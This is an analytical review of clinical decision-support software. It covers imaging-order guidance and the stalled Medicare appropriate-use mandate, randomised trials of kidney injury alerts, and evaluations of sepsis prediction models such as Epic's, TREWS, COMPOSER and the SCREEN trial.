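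The guidelines gave sound advice. Of the 425 X-rays the auditors judged unnecessary, only one showed a significant injury, compared with 111 of the 923 they judged appropriate. The exception was a probable spinal fracture in a patient with one day of back pain and no warning signs. This advice did not change decisions, however. Tay and colleagues suggest that some doctors already knew the guidelines and ordered the X-ray because they feared a lawsuit or because the patient insisted. Software that restates the guideline does not address either reason.

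Connecting the software to the ordering screen removes the extra login, but using it still takes time. Tay and colleagues cite a study of an integrated system in another emergency department, where doctors spent an average of 24 seconds more per order. They also cite a cluster-randomised trial in Germany in which imaging did not become more appropriate. Users complained that the menu lacked the reasons they needed and that choosing one took too long, and they stopped using the system when the trial ended.

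### An attempt to make consultation compulsory

A government can require doctors to use decision support software if they don't do so voluntarily. The United States passed such a law in 2014, the Protecting Access to Medicare Act, which covers patients of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a clinician ordering a CT, MRI, PET or nuclear medicine scan would have to consult approved software when placing the order. The software would then report whether the order followed "appropriate use criteria", which are guidelines from medical societies and similar bodies.

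Clinicians had to consult the criteria but did not have to follow them. Those whose orders departed from the criteria unusually often would eventually need advance permission for such scans. Payment required proof of the consultation on the claim, so much of the financial risk fell on whoever performed the scan. *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?* (Baugh, 2026), a lobbyist's article for imaging managers, names this as one of their main objections.

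The requirement covered emergency departments but exempted patients who had an emergency medical condition. ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, pointed out that the law's exemption was for a patient who "has" such a condition. Doctors often order a scan to find out whether there is an emergency, and most of these scans show none. Read literally, the exemption would have depended on a result that the doctor did not yet have. ACEP (2019) told its members that it had lobbied for a clearer exemption. The billing codes listed by MGMA, an association of medical practices, included an exemption for any "suspected or confirmed" emergency, which was broader than the law's wording. Under that code, a doctor checking a patient for a stroke could skip the software. So the requirement would probably have applied to only a minority of emergency scans.

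The government never enforced it. Voluntary reporting began in July 2018. A test period started in January 2020, during which Medicare did not refuse claims that lacked the information. CMS extended the test period several times, at first because of the Covid-19 pandemic, then paused the programme and withdrew the regulations from January 1, 2024.

The reason was administrative. The law required Medicare to check each consultation as it processed the claim, and CMS could not find a reliable way to do this without wrongly refusing payment. The American College of Radiology (ACR) quotes the agency as having "exhausted all reasonable options". Because no doctor ever faced a penalty, the episode provides no evidence on whether compulsory consultation reduces unnecessary scans.

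The 2014 law remains in force, but doctors don't currently have to consult the software, and in March 2026 the CMS page still listed no date for a restart. Radiologists want Congress to replace the scheme with a simpler one. Their proposal, the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act, is part of a wider bill on Medicare payments that members of both parties introduced on July 14, 2026, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*. Baugh thought Congress might act between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. If it doesn't, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

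The new version would still require doctors to consult the criteria, but the result would not affect payment. Software companies would report each doctor's record directly to CMS. Supporters project that Medicare would save about $2 billion over ten years, a figure ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* repeats. When Baugh wrote in June, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had not yet assessed this one. The savings depend on doctors ordering fewer scans after a consultation they are free to disregard. Doctors who often depart from the criteria would face no consequences unless Congress passed a further law, and CMS would not report on options for such a law until 2031.

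## Kidney injury alerts

An alert for acute kidney injury can give doctors a fact about the patient that they may have missed, whereas doctors who order an unnecessary X-ray often already know the guideline. The kidney alert is almost always right, but randomised trials have found no clear benefit for patients. In one trial, patients at two of the six hospitals were more likely to die if their doctors received the alert.

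### A simple rule for a condition that doctors miss

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. Causes include dehydration, severe infection and some drugs. The injury often has no symptoms, so doctors detect it by measuring creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. Under the usual rule, from the guideline group Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), a patient has acute kidney injury if creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times its lowest level in the past seven days. Larger rises count as stage 2 or 3.

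The online journal club NephJC (2021) gives the example of a patient whose creatinine doubles from 0.5 mg/dL on admission to 1.0 on the third day. Software that compares the two results will detect the change, but a doctor who looks only at the latest one can easily miss it, because 1.0 is a normal result for many adults.

The case for kidney injury alerts looked strong. According to *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (Wilson, 2025), about 15% of hospital patients develop acute kidney injury, and 10% of them die in hospital, compared with 1.5% of other patients. Doctors often fail to record the diagnosis or order basic tests. Creatinine results are already in the record, so an alert costs little and doctors don't have to enter any data. NHS England required its hospital laboratories to install such alerts in 2015, according to *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury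 in Cardiac Patients*.

This reasoning had two weak points. Many patients with kidney injury die of the illness that caused it, so the higher death rate does not show how many lives earlier detection could save. The alert also does not identify the cause, which determines the treatment. A dehydrated patient needs fluid, but extra fluid can harm a patient whose kidneys are failing because of a weak heart.

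### No benefit in Philadelphia

F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale University, led the first randomised trial, *Automated, electronic alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Shashaty and colleagues, 2015). It enrolled 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital between September 2013 and April 2014. For half of them, the software texted the responsible clinician and the ward pharmacist. The message linked to the KDIGO guidelines, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*.

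The main outcome combined the largest rise in creatinine, dialysis (filtering the blood by machine) and death within seven days, and it did not differ between the groups. In the alert group, 7.2% of patients received dialysis, compared with 5.9% under usual care, and 5.9% died, compared with 5.1%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The messages did not change care much either. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports no difference in creatinine tests, specialist consultations or prescriptions of drugs that can harm the kidneys. Consultations and dialysis increased in a subset of patients, but Medical Xpress' *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (2015) quotes Wilson as saying that "more treatment is not necessarily better".

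The creatinine results suggest another reason for the lack of benefit. In half of the usual-care patients, creatinine rose by a further 0.6% or less. Their kidney injury had stopped getting worse by the time an alert could have reached anyone, so an early warning could have prevented little.

### More deaths at two Yale hospitals

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the next trial, which was larger and used a more prominent alert. It enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System between March 2018 and December 2019. When a clinician who could write orders opened the record of a patient with kidney injury, the software randomly assigned the patient to the alert or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up message had buttons to add the diagnosis to the problem list and to open a set of suggested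 tests. It reappeared each time the clinician opened the record, until the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. In the usual-care group, the software recorded the alert without showing it.

The alert had a positive predictive value of 99.8%. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were found not to have kidney injury when the laboratory later corrected a creatinine result. The value is high partly because the alert applies the definition of the condition.

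The alert changed what doctors recorded more than how they treated patients. They added kidney injury to the problem list of 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% in the usual-care group. Within 24 hours, 38.4% of the alert group had an order for a fluid drip, compared with 34.8% of the usual-care group, and 17.0% had a urine test, compared with 14.9%. Kidney specialists saw about 24% of patients in both groups.

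The main outcome was progression to a higher stage of kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The interval excludes a relative reduction of more than 7%, so the trial ruled out a substantial benefit overall. Randomising patients instead of doctors could have hidden a benefit, but the results did not change as the trial went on.

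The death rate was 8.9% in both groups, but this average conceals a large difference between hospitals:

| Deaths within 14 days | With alert | Usual care | Relative risk (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals (5,265 patients) | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals (765 patients) | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

### Chance or harm

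At the non-teaching hospitals, a difference in deaths this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000 if the alert had no effect. Wilson and colleagues checked whether the usual-care group's death rate was unusually low by chance. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of kidney injury patients at those hospitals had died within 14 days, the same as in the usual-care group. Part of the difference arose because patients in the alert group were sicker at the start. Adjusting for their condition reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (interval 1.08 to 2.31).

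However, the 3-in-1,000 figure overstates the evidence. The researchers planned to compare the six hospitals, and divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The planned comparison is a fairer test, and it gave a p-value of 0.05, which is much weaker evidence.

The deaths at the teaching hospitals are another reason for caution. At the usual-care death rate, about 32 patients in the alert group would have died at the non-teaching hospitals, so there were about 27 more deaths than expected. By the same calculation, there were about 28 fewer deaths than expected at the teaching hospitals. If the alert is blamed for the extra deaths, it should also be credited with the reduction at the teaching hospitals, unless there is a reason to treat the two results differently.

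If the alert really harmed patients, there should also be a mechanism. Wilson first suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, which can accumulate in the lungs. If fluids had caused the deaths, accounting for them should have moved the relative risk towards 1, but it went from 1.58 to 1.59. Accounting for diuretics, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts also made little difference. Wilson reports relative risks between 1.51 and 1.61 for every factor the team tried.

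The size of the effect makes fluids an even less likely explanation. The alert group at the two non-teaching hospitals had seven more deaths per 100 patients, but across all six hospitals the alert led to a fluid drip for only about four more patients per 100. Unless the alert prompted far more drips at those two hospitals than at the other four, extra fluids could not explain all the extra deaths, even if every extra drip had been fatal.

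Wilson and colleagues also suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from more urgent care, or that fear of a lawsuit may have pushed them to do something unnecessary. Large hospitals may have more safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses. Hospital records do not capture distraction, so the team could not test that explanation directly.

Chance probably explains much of the difference, but the results do not rule out real harm. The ethics boards had waived consent because an informational alert seemed to carry minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than their description of the finding as a hypothesis for further research. The safety board's interim reviews did not separate the results by hospital, so they could not have revealed the problem during the trial.

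### Naming the drugs to stop

Wilson argues that an alert cannot work if the doctor already knows about the problem, does not care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that makes no difference to the patient. He thinks most doctors care and many don't know about the problem, so the main obstacles are the last two. The team's next alert therefore proposed an action.

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury at four hospitals. All were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may harm the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs and stomach acid suppressants. The alert prompted doctors to stop these drugs.

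Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without it. Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01). The alert may have had a small benefit or none.

Guidelines agree most strongly on stopping the painkillers, but doctors already stopped them for 79% of patients without an alert, and the alert raised this only to 82%. The alert increased the share of patients whose blood pressure drugs were stopped from 62% to 71%, but patients did no better. Experts disagree about whether stopping these drugs helps, because the drugs reduce filtration but may also improve blood flow to the kidney.

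Patients on acid suppressants did have better results with the alert, as 27% had the main outcome, compared with 31% without it. But the alert led doctors to stop the drug for only about five more patients per 100, and four fewer per 100 had the outcome. If stopping the drug were the reason, it would have to prevent a bad outcome in four out of five of these additional patients, which is hard to believe. In the study's own analysis, stopping the drug accounted for about 11% of the benefit. The rest may come from other changes in care, or the whole result may be chance.

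### Advice from a specialist team

A single instruction may not suit a condition with many causes, so the researchers next replaced the automatic message with individual advice. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 4,003 patients at seven hospitals of the Yale and Johns Hopkins systems. The software alerted a "kidney action team", a physician and a pharmacist who reviewed the record and wrote recommendations on tests, fluids, potassium, acid balance and drugs. According to Healio's *Kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024), they recommended only steps that the treating doctors had not already taken.

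The team wrote a note for every patient before the software randomised the patient. The software then delivered the notes only to the doctors of the intervention group, so the researchers could measure how much of the advice doctors would have followed without seeing it. Within 24 hours, doctors carried out 33.8% of the recommendations when they received the notes and 24.3% when they did not. The notes led to about one extra recommended step for every three patients.

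The advice increased the completion of recommended tests from 16% to 30% and of recommended drug changes from 27% to 43%, but made little difference to fluids (28% and 30%). Of the 188 doctors who answered a survey, 147 found the notes helpful. But patients did no better. The main outcome occurred in 19.8% of those whose doctors received the advice and 18.4% of the others (difference 1.4 points, interval −1.1 to 3.8). HCPLive's *Tailored EHR alerts fail to improve AKI management in hospitalized patients* reports that deaths were also similar, at 9.6% and 9.2%.

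The pooled evidence is slightly more favourable, but much of it comes from weaker designs. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, six of them randomised, with 41,837 patients in total. Deaths did not fall significantly (risk ratio 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injury worsened slightly less often with alerts (0.91, interval 0.84 to 0.99), but the randomised and non-randomised studies gave different results on this. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a Chinese trial, notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better outcomes for patients, which the randomised trials have not confirmed.

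Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts in the pooled studies (interval 5% to 28%). This is hard to interpret because dialysis is both a treatment and a sign of kidney failure, and alerted doctors may start it sooner. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

### Acting before the injury

Two recent trials tested ways to prevent kidney injury rather than respond to it. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, used a machine-learning model to identify 180 patients at the University of Chicago who were at risk but whose creatinine had not yet risen. A kidney specialist visited half of them within six hours and spoke to the treating team.

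The model identified patients at real risk, since 38.9% developed kidney injury within a week. But the visits did not reduce kidney injury, which developed in 42% of visited patients and 36% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Treating teams also fully followed only 41% of the specialists' advice on drugs and fluids, perhaps because the patients' kidneys still looked normal.

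The trial also revealed a difficulty for emergency departments, where doctors often have no earlier creatinine result for comparison. In Chicago, 39 of the 180 patients had no result from before their admission. The researchers later found that their rule had missed kidney injury that was probably present on arrival in 22 of the enrolled patients.

The other trial, BigpAK-2, did find a benefit (Zarbock and colleagues, 2025, as described by Churpek and colleagues). It enrolled 1,180 patients who had undergone surgery and whose urine contained an early marker of kidney stress. Half received the protective measures that KDIGO recommends, such as avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys and closely monitoring blood flow. Moderate or severe kidney injury developed in 14.4% of them, compared with 22.3% of those who received usual care.

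BigpAK-2 differed from the alert trials mainly in how much care changed. In BigpAK-2, 47% of the intervention group received the full set of measures, compared with 5% of the usual-care group. Per 100 patients, 42 more received the measures and about eight fewer developed moderate or severe injury. At the same ratio, the five-percentage-point increase in stopped drugs in the 2023 alert trial would prevent about one case per 100 patients, too few for a trial of that size to detect reliably. This comparison is rough because the patients and measures differed. The kidney action team's notes changed care more than that alert did, but many of the extra steps were tests, which help only if the result leads to a useful treatment.

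Doctors can also know about the injury and still not provide the recommended care. *Implementation of the kidney protection strategy in critically ill patients* (2026) followed 258 intensive care patients with moderate or severe kidney injury in five European centres, and only 31% received the complete set of measures. Staff were least often able to keep blood pressure high enough, which is difficult in a very sick patient even with reminders.

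An alert is more likely to help with a condition that doctors overlook and can readily treat. *Changes in clinical practice patterns and outcomes of hyponatremia* (2026) argues that this makes low blood sodium a better target than kidney injury, because many causes of kidney injury have no specific treatment. Even when a patient is taking a drug that may harm the kidneys, the right action is often unclear. Jay Koyner, one of the Chicago researchers, told Pharmacy Times (2026) that further studies need to establish which drug changes help patients at risk without causing other harm.

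## Sepsis prediction alerts

No test can confirm or rule out sepsis, and most sepsis alerts are for patients who don't have it. Kidney injury alerts, by contrast, are almost always right because two creatinine results show whether a patient meets the definition. Teams at Johns Hopkins and in San Diego reported fewer deaths with machine-learning sepsis alerts, but neither team randomised patients, and randomised trials have not yet shown convincingly that sepsis alerts save lives.

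### An emergency that no test can confirm

Sepsis is an out-of-control response to infection that damages the body's organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and about 270,000 of them die, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. Doctors give antibiotics and intravenous fluids, take blood cultures to identify the microbe, and measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

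A patient with sepsis can deteriorate within hours, which is the main argument for an alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, cite studies that link prompt fluids and antibiotics to lower mortality. An alert can save lives by speeding up treatment only if the link is causal and the doctor has not already started treatment.

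The early signs of sepsis, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. Under the current international definition, Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if an infection has caused organ dysfunction. This definition does not help much at the bedside, because it describes what has happened to the patient rather than something a doctor can measure. To apply it to hospital records, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted an infection as suspected if a clinician had ordered a culture and the patient had received at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. They defined organ dysfunction as a rise of two points or more in the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing.

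The label therefore depends on what doctors did. An elderly man with pneumonia and failing kidneys is recorded as a sepsis case if a doctor takes cultures and treats him with antibiotics, but not if the doctor misses the infection. The patients whom an alert could help most are thus missing from the sepsis cases that researchers use to test it. An alert can also make its own prediction count as correct by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that turn the patient into a case.

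Billing codes are no more reliable. In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026) found that recorded sepsis rose dramatically in spring 2017 at the English hospitals they studied, and they thought the rise was unlikely to reflect more illness.

### Simple scores and learned models

The oldest alerts count abnormal signs. They fire when a patient meets at least two of the four criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which NEJM Clinician lists as a temperature below 36°C or above 38°C, more than 20 breaths a minute, a pulse above 90, and a white blood cell count below 4,000 or above 12,000 per cubic millimetre. A young adult with flu, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100 meets two of the criteria, so SIRS alerts tend to be frequent and often wrong.

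The quick SOFA score (qSOFA) triggers an alert when a patient has at least two of three signs, which are fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It needs no blood test, but it can miss early sepsis. NEWS2, a British score, gives points for each abnormal vital sign and typically triggers an alert at a total of five.

English hospitals still rely on scores of this kind. Honeyford's team sent freedom of information requests to the NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) that have emergency departments. Of 85 trusts with electronic records, 59 had digital sepsis alerts, and 46 of those used NEWS2. The team found no trust using an algorithm learned from data.

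A machine-learning model can use many more facts, such as age, earlier diagnoses and trends in laboratory results. It gives each patient a score, usually updated every few minutes, and the hospital sets the threshold at which clinicians see an alert. Researchers often summarise a model's performance by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it measures how well a model ranks patients but not how many of its alerts are correct.

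### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis, and discarded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

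The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the threshold the hospital used:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% |
| Share of all hospital stays with an alert | 18% |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. Clinicians who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

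Many of the sepsis patients the model did identify were already receiving antibiotics on time. It flagged 6,971 stays, and only 183 of these involved patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly. Clinicians would therefore have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert could have brought forward.

Epic replied that the threshold was low and suited a team that wants to assess many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". Tuning is reasonable, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would have meant catching fewer than a third of the cases, and the low AUC shows that no threshold would have worked well.

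Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to the way Epic labelled its training data. Epic trained the model on cases billed as sepsis and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to recognise sepsis that doctors had already recognised. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score.

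A later Michigan study tested this suspicion. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% overall, but 63% when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53%, close to guessing, when they used only data from before a blood culture order. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

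The original model gave almost no advance warning in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers about 146,000 visits to two county hospitals in Houston. Within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis.

### The revised Epic model

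Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company began work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. The new model combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can refit it to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

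Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. Clinicians saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
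| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians' first tests or treatment | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

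The new version was better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the right threshold varied so much between sites that one hospital could not safely use another's. The model ranked patients best at the two sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department, but gave clinicians the least advance warning there.

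The 60% also overstates how many patients the model could help. The model cannot score patients reliably in the first hour, before a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% to 54% of cases. In an emergency department, the excluded patients are likely to include some of the sickest, although doctors may not need software to recognise them.

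The model can look accurate even when most of its alerts are wrong, depending on whether its accuracy is measured per patient or per prediction. It produces a new score every 15 minutes. In a patient-level analysis, the model is counted as correct if a patient's highest score before sepsis passed the threshold, regardless of its other scores. A prediction-level analysis evaluates every score by whether sepsis followed within a set period, which is closer to what a doctor who sees an alert wants to know.

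Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version was running silently and without local refitting. The AUC was 0.86 per patient, with six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the number of alerts, but note that it cannot make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53. An early false alert can silence a later correct one, and patients who eventually develop sepsis often have early false alerts.

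The model's performance also varied with age. It flagged about a third of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34, but it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group. An emergency department with many elderly patients would get far more false alerts than expected from the overall numbers.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

In the best-known study of a sepsis alert in routine use, Johns Hopkins University tested the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model, for two years at five hospital sites with about 2,000 clinicians.

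*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital in the group where TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two SIRS criteria and had a sign of organ dysfunction. The new alert was a non-interruptive note in the corner of the patient's record. It indicated a risk of sepsis and listed the reasons, and clinicians could open a page to confirm or reject it.

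Hopkins clinicians evaluated 89% of the TREWS alerts, whereas staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The Hopkins clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts. TREWS flagged 82% of the patients with sepsis. These results suggest that doctors will read a machine-learning alert if it is right often enough and does not block their work.

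Among patients whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were about 18% less likely to die than the others. Scientific American's headline credited the algorithm with the reduction.

Both groups in that comparison had TREWS alerts, and they differed only in how quickly a clinician responded. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the case is obvious, the test results are already back or the department is quiet. Each of these could also help the patient survive.

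Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed how large this problem could be by simulating an alert that had no effect. They took the records of patients with sepsis from two groups of emergency visits and assigned each patient an imaginary alert at a random time after triage. Patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L by then had a 60% chance of being placed in the "prompt response" group. Patients not placed in that group formed the comparison group.

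| Invented alert | "Prompt response" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First group of visits: deaths in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| First group of visits: median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Second group of visits: deaths in hospital | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Second group of visits: median time to antibiotics | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |

Patients in the first group appeared to benefit greatly even though no clinician had seen an alert. The difference in deaths disappeared when Nemati and colleagues adjusted for whether a lactate result was present. Having a lactate result usually means that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and such patients get faster care.

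The Hopkins team replied that the exercise rested on unrealistic assumptions about how clinicians behave, and that adjusting for such signs of ongoing care did not change their results. Both sides have commercial interests. Suchi Saria, who led the TREWS work, founded a company that develops the system, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a company and developed a rival system.

The invented alert shows that this kind of comparison can find a large benefit where none exists, but not that it did so at Hopkins. The adjustment in the reply is reassuring only about factors that hospital records capture, and it is hard to tell from a record how busy or worried a doctor was. Even if the whole difference were causal, it would measure the value of responding to an alert quickly, not of having one. The high uptake is therefore better established than the fall in deaths.

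### COMPOSER in San Diego

Another system, COMPOSER, is a deep-learning model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego. Its developers compared 705 days before they introduced it with 145 days afterwards, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. They used a statistical model of earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without it.

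The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full sepsis bundle, the recommended set of early tests and treatments, rose by 5.0 percentage points.

This comparison includes every patient with sepsis, however quickly clinicians responded, so it avoids the main weakness of the TREWS study. But it has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after design. The earlier period included the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the later one lasted less than five months. If patients arrived at a steady rate, about 1,060 came in the later period, and the estimated benefit is about 20 fewer deaths.

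The bundle is also unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. Per 100 patients with sepsis, five more received the bundle and about two fewer died, so the bundle would have had to save about two of every five additional patients who received it. Some patients may have benefited from faster treatment that the bundle measure does not capture, but part of the fall probably has another cause.

### A language model added to COMPOSER

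The San Diego team later connected a language model to COMPOSER. When COMPOSER's prediction is uncertain, the language model uses the clinical notes to refine it. A note may mention a cough, a recent operation or another explanation for the fever that does not appear in the laboratory results.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the sepsis tool with and without the language model in the same emergency departments. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25% to 30% of alerts from the original version and 18% to 22% of alerts from the version with the language model. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but chance could explain the difference.

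This measures whether clinicians agreed with the alert, which is weaker evidence than whether the alert was correct. The language model reads clinicians' notes, so agreement may rise because the system repeats a suspicion already in them. The original Epic model had a similar problem with antibiotic orders.

The abstract reports 2,539 alerts over 20 months with the original version and 1,978 over eight months with the language model. If these counts are complete, alerts rose from about 127 to 247 a month, and clinicians rejected more alerts each month, even though they rejected a smaller percentage. The abstract does not report deaths or other patient outcomes, so the language model's effect on patients is unknown.

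### Randomised trials on wards and in emergency departments

SCREEN, the largest published randomised trial of sepsis alerts, tested a simple score, qSOFA, at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design that randomised 45 wards, five at a time, to switch from a hidden qSOFA alert to a visible one. The visible alert went to nurses and doctors, who had to acknowledge it.

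The trial's analysis covered 60,055 patients. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that 3.2% of patients with the visible alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without it. But after adjustment for time, ward and other factors, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (interval 7% to 23%).

The two results differ because patients with the visible alert came mostly from later months, when Covid-19 was more common. On admission, 11.8% of them had Covid-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 15.8%. Equal death rates among sicker patients could mean that the alert saved lives. But the size of the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model predicted deaths during a pandemic.

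The size of the reported benefit is another reason for caution. Critical Care Reviews gives one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, which implies about 143 fewer deaths. Among the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert, 80.8% started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2% of those who triggered a hidden one, a difference of about 370 patients. If these extra prescriptions explained the whole benefit, they would have had to save nearly two in five of the patients who received them. Earlier treatment of the others, more fluids, or the training that accompanied the alert might account for some of the benefit. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes training sessions, feedback, audits and an awareness campaign.

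The visible alert may also have caused harm. Calls for the cardiac arrest team were more common, and more patients started dialysis (4.5% compared with 3.6%). The odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher (interval 3% to 65%). Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. Some of these differences may come from the same shift in patients that makes the death rates hard to compare.

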